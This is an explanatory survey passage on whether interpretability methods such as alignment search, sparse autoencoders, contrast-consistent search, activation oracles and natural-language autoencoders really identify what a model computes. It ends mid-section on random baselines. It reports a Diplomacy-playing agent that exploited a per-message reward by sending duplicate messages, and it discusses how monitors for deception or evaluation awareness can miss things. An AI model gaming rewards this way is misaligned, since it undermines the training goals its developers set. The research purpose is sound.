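Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations, so everything it finds is a straight line or a flat subspace. But the definition of a match between a network and an algorithm doesn't require this. The alignment map could be any reversible function, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

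1. The possible inputs could be listed one after another, as all finite texts could.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each step of the algorithm and still leave one spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

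Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for real models. For example, they prove that a randomly initialised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely keeps all inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision.

The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. In the equality puzzle, (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), each input produces a different activation, so the activation identifies the input. The map can then look up whether *w* = *x*, store the result in one coordinate, and keep the input's identity in the remaining ones.

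The experimenter now copies the "*w* = *x*" coordinate from the source into the base. This pairs the label of (a, a, b, c) with "no match" for *w* and *x*, a combination that no input produces. The reverse map can therefore turn the combination into any activation from which the network outputs True, and the third assumption guarantees that there is one. The table can have an entry like this for every possible swap, so the network always gives the output that the algorithm predicts, even if the network never compares *w* with *x* and the comparison is built into the map instead.

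The fifth assumption covers the case where the experimenter swaps nothing. The map and its reverse then cancel out and leave the activation unchanged, so they can't correct a wrong answer.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, using small reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On the equality puzzle, their most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in randomly initialised networks, where guessing would give about 50%. In trained networks, linear maps found the equality checks in the early layers but much less well in the third, while non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. The experimenter's choice of map therefore affected where the network seemed to hold the equality checks.

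They also tried the indirect-object task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested had one inner step, which registers whether the giver is the first or second of the two names. Their non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The maps could also align the algorithm with fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, though less well than with the random versions. In the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

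The theorem doesn't cover models that fail at the task, since they break its fifth assumption. Such a model can still get a perfect score on interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because IIA measures only the answers the model gives after a swap, and the map used for the swap can supply what the model lacks. Since the model fails at the task on its own, a perfect score can't mean that it runs the algorithm.

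Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences that weren't in the training data, so the maps had not just memorised sentences. But IIA was low when the test sentences also used new names. On the equality puzzle, IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps for an algorithm whose only inner variable was the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. An experimenter can therefore catch some false matches by testing on names, objects or sentence patterns that the map wasn't trained on. Passing such a test makes memorisation less likely, but it doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm.

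The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't act as lookup tables. This restriction helps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability at the task, as one would hope if the maps were measuring something in the model.

But restricting the search to linear maps assumes something about how the network encodes information, which is part of what the experimenter is trying to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store sequences in a non-linear form. A linear search could miss a variable stored this way and lead the experimenter to reject the right algorithm. Allowing more complicated maps to avoid this raises the scores but makes them weaker evidence, and there is no principle for deciding how complicated the maps should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation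 dilemma, and recommend linear maps only when there is independent reason to think that the feature is encoded linearly.

Linear maps can also mislead. Some scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they may have supplied part of the answer. The disputed direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear, so allowing only linear maps wouldn't have prevented that problem.

### Several explanations of one small network

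In a large model, a researcher who finds two explanations might hope that a more thorough search would eliminate one of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, which take inputs that are true or false and return true or false. Even with the behaviour fixed and the whole network open to inspection, the usual criteria did not single out one explanation:

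- Different circuits in the same network could each reproduce its behaviour.
- The same circuit could have more than one interpretation.
- Several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network.
- The same algorithm could match different subspaces of a network.

Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate, so they can't have missed a better explanation, and several explanations still met their criteria. There is reason to think large models have the same problem to the same degree, though this result doesn't show it. Wu and colleagues expect more correct matches when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple, as is usually the case with language models.

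Some of these rival explanations can be true together, so a researcher can ignore the disagreement between them. For example, a network that checks both *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* also fits an algorithm that lists only the first check as a separate step, just as "he drove to work" and "he took the motorway to work" can describe the same journey. Other rivals, such as the explanations that the neuron detects doctors or that it detects men, lead to different predictions for untested inputs, so the researcher needs new experiments to decide between them.

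### Backup components and the choice of replacement

One reason that several circuits can fit is that networks often have spare ways to produce an answer, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose, in a made-up case, that the main head adds 3 to Mary's lead over John, and that a backup head adds nothing until the main head fails, when it adds 2. An experimenter could run three tests:

| Test | Mary's lead | Apparent contribution |
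|---|---|---|
| Disable the main head and let the backup respond | falls from 3 to 2 | main head: 1 |
| Disable the main head and hold the backup at its usual value | falls from 3 to 0 | main head: 3 |
| Disable only the backup head | stays at 3 | backup head: 0 |

All of these results are correct. The main head contributed 3 to the model's answer in this run, and the model would lose 1 without that head. But she would mislead readers if she reported either number simply as the head's importance, because the two measure different things. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and others, who found that patching a whole component in a large language model can give a false negative because other components compensate for the change.

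Backup heads also complicate the argument about dormant routes. A backup head does almost nothing on ordinary inputs and becomes active only after an intervention, but it is a real part of how the model behaves when something goes wrong. Dormancy alone therefore doesn't show whether a route is an accident of geometry or a working backup.

Testing one part at a time can also hide work that several parts do together. When Wu and colleagues searched for the order of the names in the combined attention output of layer 8, they reached an IIA of about 48%. When they searched each of the layer's 12 heads separately, every head had an IIA of 0%. The two heads that earlier work had singled out in this layer reached less than 20% together. A head that shifts the model's preference without changing its answer gets the same IIA as a head that does nothing, so an experimenter who tested the heads one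 by one could conclude that none of them carries the information.

The value a researcher substitutes for an activation can also reverse the result of a causal test. For example, a head might output 5 on every indirect-object sentence, and later layers might work properly only if they receive a value close to 5. If she replaces the output with 0, the model fails and the head looks essential. If she replaces it with its average, which is also 5, nothing changes and the head looks irrelevant. The model depends on that constant 5, but the head carries no information about which name to choose.

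The same choice affects tests of whole circuits. To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, researchers usually disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. A circuit that depends on constants from the rest of the network could pass if they replace the outside activations with averages but fail if they use zeros. The average also depends on the sentences used to compute it, which is why Wang and colleagues chose sentences with three unrelated names. A claim that a head is necessary or that a circuit is sufficient is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaced the missing activations and whether other components could respond.

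### Validation is not identification

Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If people who took a training course earn more than people who didn't, the course may have raised their pay, or more motivated people may have signed up. Measuring the gap more precisely won't help choose between these explanations. But if a lottery decided who got a place, motivation should be about equal in the two groups and can't explain the gap. Economists call this *identification*, which means that, given stated assumptions, the evidence fits only one explanation.

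Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability research often skips this step. A score such as IIA shows that an intervention had the predicted effect. It doesn't show that only the proposed mechanism could have produced that effect. Each common method needs further assumptions to get from one to the other:

| Method | Usual evidence | What the researcher must also assume |
|---|---|---|
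| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch opens no dormant route, the circuit includes every route that matters, and the score measures the behaviour in question |
| Distributed alignment search | High IIA | The search found a real match instead of an accident of training the map, and the match holds under intervention |
| Sparse autoencoders | Strengthening one dictionary entry changes the model's behaviour | The dictionary contains the features that the model itself uses, each entry stands for one concept and can't be split further, and no important feature is missing |
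| Probing, then removing what the probe found | Removal changes the model's behaviour | The concept sits in a small part of the network, the removal takes out all of it, and the change in behaviour is due to the concept |

These assumptions can fail. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder's dictionary were missing from a smaller one's. This makes it harder to claim that either dictionary lists the model's own features, even if strengthening a feature reliably changes what the model does.

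To see how often researchers state their assumptions, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including Wang et al., Geiger et al. and Makelov et al. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five papers used a score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three others did this in part. The remaining two, both about how interpretability methods fail, kept the score separate from the assumptions.

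This evidence is limited because Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them. They say the results can't show how common the problem is across the field. They also make at least one error in describing the papers, giving the indirect-object circuit 10 attention heads instead of 26.

In a further check, two people classified 30 papers and again found none with a section dedicated to assumptions. This result adds little, because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section. The number of papers that substituted a score for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The two people agreed on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions only 57% of the time, not much more often than by chance.

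The argument itself doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal claim needs assumptions however many papers state them. Lin and Liu propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one;
4. test each core assumption, show how the result would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
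5. explain what would be left of the conclusion if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu accept that such sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for real tests instead of a completed checklist. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that authors who make no causal claim can state this and skip the rest.

For the indirect-object circuit, researchers following this proposal would state that the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, that their patches open no others, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. They could look for dormant routes by removing the disconnected part of each direction, as Makelov and colleagues did, while acknowledging that this check can also count against a good direction. If the patches did open dormant routes, the researchers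 could still say that patching changes which name the model gives. That would help someone who wants to control the model, but it would no longer support a claim about how GPT-2 chooses the name without intervention.

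## Searching a model without naming the target first

An engineer who doesn't suspect the hospital tag can still use an *unsupervised* method, which searches a network without examples labelled with the right answer. The activations of a large network contain far more patterns than anyone could read, so every such method needs a rule for choosing which ones to return. In place of labels, the rule relies on an assumption about what important patterns look like. The search returns a direction, a list of texts or a sentence, and someone still has to recognise what it represents.

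### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that each feature lies along a straight line in the space of activations, and that only a few features are present in any one input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to decades of research on sparse coding, which describes signals as sums of a few basic patterns.

An SAE takes an activation *x*, computes a much longer list of numbers *z*, and then rebuilds the activation from *z*:

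*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each column of *W*₂ is one entry of the dictionary, called a latent, and points in one direction. The matching number in *z* gives the latent's strength. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The rest is a sparsity penalty that increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent, so the loss is lowest when a few latents account for each activation. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

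The cat network shows what this loss favours. Suppose every latent's direction has length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty just by using longer directions and smaller strengths. The ears' contribution, (2, 1), and the tail's, (−1, 2), both have length √5, or about 2.24, and their sum, (1, 3), has length √10, or about 3.16. All the dictionaries below rebuild the activations perfectly, so they differ only in the penalty (before multiplying by λ):

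| The photograph shows | Latents for ears and for tail | The same, plus a latent for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| ears only | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| tail only | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| ears and tail | 4.47 | 3.16 |

If many photographs show both ears and a tail, the loss favours a separate latent for the combination, even though the network doesn't use the tail. The dictionary therefore depends on which features occur together in the data as well as on how the network uses them.

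Researchers must then label the latents, usually by collecting the texts that activate each one most strongly and describing what those texts have in common. A dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers often give this job to a language model. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used an SAE with about 262,000 latents to study an AI agent that plays a board game. They had a language model describe candidate latents and rate how interesting each one was from 1 to 5, then dropped those rated below 3 and grouped the rest. They told the model to give a 5 to latents that reveal bugs or learned behaviour and a 1 to latents that reflect only formatting or punctuation.

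That is a reasonable way to save time, but a shortcut can look like formatting, so a latent for the tag in the corner of an X-ray might get a 1. Even a good label describes only the inputs that activate a latent, so a researcher still needs a causal test to show that the model uses the latent. Readable latents are also weak evidence of learned structure, since SAEs can produce them from networks with random weights.

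### Looking for knowledge by its logic

Other methods look for one kind of feature without being told where it is or which examples have it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model knows even when it writes something false. They assumed that truth has a logical structure that few other features share: if a statement is true, its negation is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

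1. Take a yes-or-no question and write both answers after it. For example, *x*⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and *x*⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the difference between these two words doesn't dominate.
3. Use a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability *p* that the statement is true.
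4. Adjust the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by always outputting 0.5, so the second part pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give the minimum, 0.

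None of these steps uses the right answers. But a probe that is certain and wrong about every question also has a loss of 0, so someone must decide which of its outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy under both readings and kept the higher figure, which requires labelled answers. They also describe how statements joined with "and" could, in principle, settle this without labels.

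CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their preference for one answer, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions answered wrongly, to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model stayed about the same, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. One would expect this if the CCS probe had found something closer to the model's knowledge than the model's answers are.

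### Why the logic doesn't single out knowledge

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that knowledge is far from the only thing that satisfies this loss. Let *h* be any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, *h* could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose a probe gives *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*. Its loss on every question is

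[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = [*h* − *h*]² + 0² = 0,

because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. This probe answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" and also to "Are cats reptiles?", so it knows nothing about cats, but no probe can have a lower loss.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them, since a linear probe may be unable to compute a given property from the activations. The proof that an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm has a similar limit. Still, the CCS proof means that a low loss is no reason to think the probe has found knowledge. Which property it finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, the wording of the prompt, and the search's random starting point.

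Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by using the activations of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They also tried two simpler unsupervised methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and *k*-means, which sorts the data into clusters. With ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and *k*-means detected which word was at the end, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly.

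A more realistic distraction gave a similar result. The experimenters chose Alice's opinion of each review at random and put it in the prompt, which also described her as an expert whose answers everyone copied. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A third experiment asked for the topic of a text, and the prompt included examples in which Alice misclassified companies because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt didn't give her answer for the new text, but when that text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes still answered as she would have. PCA and *k*-means mostly gave the right topic.

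The probe in the second experiment may have found Alice's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could instead be checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matches the one at the end of the prompt. Both explanations predict the same answers on every prompt in the experiment, so the probe's accuracy can't distinguish between them.

Farquhar and colleagues also questioned whether the logic in CCS contributes much. PCA doesn't use it, yet the two methods agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally improved accuracy, particularly for PCA and *k*-means. They argue that this instruction shouldn't matter if the methods detect knowledge. However, the instruction could change which knowledge the model uses to answer.

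The added words and opinions divided the data neatly in half, which few natural distractions would do. So the experiments don't show that CCS usually fails, and CCS worked well on the ordinary film reviews. But a researcher without labels can't tell whether her data contain a distraction like Alice's opinions. Burns has suggested that a model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be logically consistent.

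### What later work on unsupervised elicitation changed

One response is to reduce the influence of distracting features such as Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS, after subtracting the difference between "Yes" and "No", implicitly assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is the knowledge it is meant to find. The paper's method sorts the activations into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster to weaken those other features.

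Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead replaced the objective. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with a model's predictions instead of its activations. It looks for a set of labels *D* that maximises

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P* measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, by summing the log probabilities it gives them. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

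With this method, Wen and colleagues matched the accuracy of training on correct labels for both maths solutions and common misconceptions. The method also did better than training on crowd workers' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. ICM reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for human annotators. These results are much stronger than those of CCS and show that researchers can sometimes train a model well without labelled examples.

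Wen and colleagues then designed a task that ICM couldn't solve. They made pairs of poems and labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model presumably judged poems by other criteria, and nothing in ICM's objective favored mentions of the sun.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on harder data. One of these methods is related to ICM but uses less compute, and repeatedly asks a model to label examples using its own earlier labels. When maths problems included a character who agreed with one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and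 a change of tense by less than 2. This contrast fits the idea that the methods follow whatever is most prominent to the model.

Another test used public statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked about accuracy, all but one group of methods still matched the political labels better. Someone using one of the methods that did so to find true statements would mostly be sorting the statements by political leaning.

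Real data may also contain few examples of what the researcher is looking for. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of which were safe, then tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. Apart from one method that had been trained on labelled examples of an easier task, none ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when every maths solution in the training set was wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as they did with a balanced set.

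Canavan and colleagues knew about these failures because they had the right answers for their test data. On a task that people can't judge, such as spotting covert lawbreaking by an AI, the same failure could go undetected until it caused serious harm. Unsupervised elicitation has become much more effective since 2022, but it still depends on the target concept being prominent in the model.

### Comparing a model with a reference

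*Model diffing* narrows the search by comparing a model with another, often the same model before further training. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. She then looks for inputs or words that explain the difference. She doesn't need to know what changed, but she has to assume the difference contains what matters.

Suppose further training doubles the tail's contribution in the cat network and changes nothing else. For a photograph with ears and a tail, the activation moves from (1, 3) to (0, 5), so the difference is (−1, 2). Diffing correctly shows that the tail's contribution changed, but this change doesn't affect the cat score, which is still 2 × 0 + 5 = 5. The ears determine the score in both versions, but they don't appear in the difference because their contribution stayed the same. Similarly, a company that compares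 a hiring model with its earlier version won't find a bias that both versions share.

How a model was trained also affects how easy it is to read what the training changed. Earlier work found that training on one narrow subject leaves traces that are unusually easy to read, so a method might do better on such a model than on one with more varied training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) mixed in an equal amount of ordinary conversation when they trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

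Researchers can also compare two training runs. Yan and colleagues trained their game-playing agent twice, and only one run succeeded. The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch of games, but their SAE latents began to differ at the sixth. Nearly all of the difference came from one latent. The researchers read the texts that activated it and found that it corresponded to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. The agent in the failed run never learned to use that command correctly. Without the successful run as a reference, this latent would have looked unremarkable, because it stayed constant in the failed run.

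### Searching for changes in behaviour

In unsupervised steering, the experimenter searches for ways to change a model's behaviour rather than for patterns in its activations. She adds a vector of fixed length to the activations at one layer, and a program adjusts the vector's direction to change the activations in later layers, or the output, as much as possible. She repeats this to find directions that differ from the earlier ones, then reads what the model writes with each vector. She assumes that the model uses directions with large effects to control its behaviour.

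In the cat network, adding (*x*, *y*) to the activation changes the cat score by 2*x* + *y*. The vector of length 1 with the largest effect points along (2, 1) and raises the score by about 2.24. This is the ear direction, so the search has found it without anyone naming ears as the target.

But suppose that ears added (3, −1) instead of (2, 1). They would still raise the score by 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and the search would still return (2, 1), even though ears no longer move the activation in that direction. The search finds the direction that later layers are most sensitive to, even if no photograph moves the activation that way. Like patching, it can therefore lead the experimenter to an unused route.

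She also has to choose the vector's length. A vector that is too short may do nothing noticeable, and one that is too long can turn the model's writing into gibberish, which is also a large change in behaviour. She then has to judge which changes reveal something about the model and which only show that she has disrupted it.

### Asking another model to read the activations

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with some extra training, which answers questions about the original model's activations. For example, Karvonen and colleagues could take activations from a model as it read a film review, insert them into the oracle and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle doesn't see the review. Its prompt contains placeholders, and the researchers add an activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each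 placeholder:

new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

Dividing by ‖*v*‖ gives every inserted activation the same length relative to *h*, so the oracle can read activations from many sources. The division also discards their original length. The oracle therefore cannot distinguish the activation (2, 1) from (4, 2) or, in model diffing, a tiny difference between two models from a large one in the same direction.

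The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone they ask for;
- yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true;
- predictions of up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives.

The experimenters knew the right answer to every training example. They assume that an oracle that learns to answer these questions can also answer questions whose answers nobody knows. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence for this. Oracles could often recover information that a model had learned in further training, such as a secret word, even though the information wasn't in the prompt and the oracles had never trained on such models.

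Someone still has to choose the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It tried the two options in both orders, because the oracle might favor whichever came last, and in one version it also required the oracle to answer with one of the two words. An oracle limited to these options can't say that the model believes neither, or that it is thinking about something else. An open question such as "What is the model trying to do?" hints less at the answer, but makes it easier for the oracle to make something up.

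The secrets in these tests were missing from the prompts, so an oracle couldn't get the answer by working out what the prompt said, as it could in ordinary use. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem as text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and answers from that. Suppose a model reads about a patient with a fever and a cough. The oracle might correctly infer from those words that the patient has flu, but its answer would be wrong about the model if the model had made no such inference.

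An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what activations represent and what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, the activations may not represent deception, or the oracle may be unable to describe it.

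Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) don't require a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Slava Chalnev developed the idea independently. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. The description plays the same part as the list *z* in an SAE, but people can read it directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as the advantage over earlier tools, whose output needs further interpretation.

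The assumption is that if the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description correctly states what the activation represents. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a false description can also help with reconstruction. The two models could come to use "a dog in the snow" as a code for an activation about something else, as long as both used it the same way. A description could also include invented details that the reconstructor ignores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless read as plausible interpretations of the model, but this is not evidence that they are faithful.

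Invented content is also hard to identify. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that says a text is about dogs when it is actually a baking recipe. Reading the text shows that the description is wrong about the text, but can't rule out that the model's computation involved dogs. Because this is unlikely but possible, the paper calls such descriptions "implausible" instead of false.

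One possible check is to delete a claim from a description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the claim wasn't needed for the reconstruction and may be invented. If it does, the claim carries information about the activation, but it could still be part of a code. Another check is whether the descriptions help investigators find something that experimenters have hidden in a model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they do. This shows the tool is useful overall, but any particular sentence in a description could still be wrong.

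### Generating hypotheses and then testing them

Yan and colleagues tested whether the output of an unsupervised search holds up. Their agent was a large language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They wanted to know how its behaviour changed during training, and used three sources of hypotheses, based mainly on records of 900 games from the successful run:

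- Language models summarised the games, and another language model used the summaries to propose what had changed.
- An SAE processed the records, and the researchers looked for latents whose activity rose or fell during training. A language model then labelled them.
- A language model sorted latents with similar labels into groups, each with one description.

The SAE came from Gemma, a different language model that processed the records. The hypotheses are therefore about what the agent wrote, not the computation inside it.

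To test a hypothesis, they took one passage of 250 tokens from the first five batches of training and another from the last five. Three language models judged which came later, first without the hypothesis and then with it. A hypothesis counted as significant if it improved their accuracy and the difference was unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.05). Each test nominally used 50 pairs of passages. Three people who had developed the training environment also rated hypotheses from each source as helpful or not, and as interpretable or not:

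| Source of the hypotheses | Significant | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries by language models | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |
| Individual SAE latents | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Groups of SAE latents | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |

The experts rated the summaries highest, but they did worst in the test. The summaries described broad strategies, such as proposing a pact while planning an attack, which are interesting but hard to spot in 250 tokens. The groups described details, such as adopting the persona of Napoleon or dividing the map into "your area" and "my area". A short passage is a fairer test of a detail than of a strategy, so the results don't show that the summaries were false.

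The 90% figure is also less impressive than it looks because of how Yan and colleagues chose the passages. For a hypothesis that the agent imitated Napoleon more as training went on, they chose a later passage in which the agent imitated Napoleon and a random earlier passage. A judge who knew the hypothesis could be right by picking the passage with Napoleon, even if the agent imitated him just as often at the start. The test therefore shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour from its description, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour increased.

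Yan and colleagues also tried choosing both passages at random. The average improvement was similar: 8.3 percentage points with either method for the summaries, and 7.0 with random passages instead of 8.0 for the SAE features. This is somewhat reassuring, but they gave no separate result for the groups. Some of the reported *p*-values also don't fit a sample of 50 pairs. For example, one latent improved accuracy by 35 points with *p* = 0.071, but an improvement that large would be significant with 50 pairs. That test may have used fewer pairs, or the value may include a correction. With human judges and passages, 10 of 18 hypotheses reduced accuracy.

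Yan and colleagues also found something they hadn't expected. The agent received a small reward for each message it sent, and one SAE latent showed that it had begun sending duplicates. While reading the records that this latent led them to, they noticed that the agent was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. They confirmed both patterns by searching the records for repeated text.

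### Where the prior knowledge goes

None of these methods would require an investigator to think of floor-buffing before she examined the hiring system that rejected clerks who didn't mention it. That is a real advantage over a causal test. But whether she would find the rule depends on what she already believes about hiring:

- An SAE might have a latent for cleaning floors, but she would have to notice it among thousands of others and not dismiss it as irrelevant to a clerk's job.
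- Diffing would reveal the rule only if she had a reference model that didn't follow it.
- Steering might find a direction that turns rejections into acceptances, if she chose the hiring decision as the behaviour to change.
- An oracle might tell her that the applicant lacked experience, and she would probably find this easier to believe than the truth.

An investigator who searches without naming a target doesn't have to put her prior knowledge into a hypothesis, but it still affects the search through the objective, the reference model or her reading of the results. The same problem occurs elsewhere in science. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often choose the settings of an unsupervised method by checking whether the results agree with what they already know. An investigator who chose settings this way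 while studying a hiring model would keep those that returned sensible criteria. She might discard those that returned an odd criterion, such as floor-buffing, because she took it for noise.

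## Comparing findings with random baselines and repeated runs

An investigator who doesn't know the right answer can still run her method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. This is called a *random baseline*. Suppose the method's explanation of a hiring model scores 0.9. If its explanation of the random network also scores 0.9, the first score is no evidence that the method found something the hiring model had learned. Sutter and colleagues got perfect IIA from randomly initialised models, so even a perfect score may not show that a method has found something learned. The investigator can also repeat the original analysis from a different random starting point and check whether she gets the same result.

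### Two early versions of the check

Researchers first used random baselines in this way on heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. Replacing the weights destroys what a network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change. With some popular methods, the heatmaps barely changed. They mostly traced the outlines of objects in the photograph, so they looked sensible regardless of what the network had learned.

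Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with a similar problem for probes. A probe that tells nouns from verbs may have found grammar in the activations, or it may have memorised which words are nouns. A control task gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. No network has learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang then calculate

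selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

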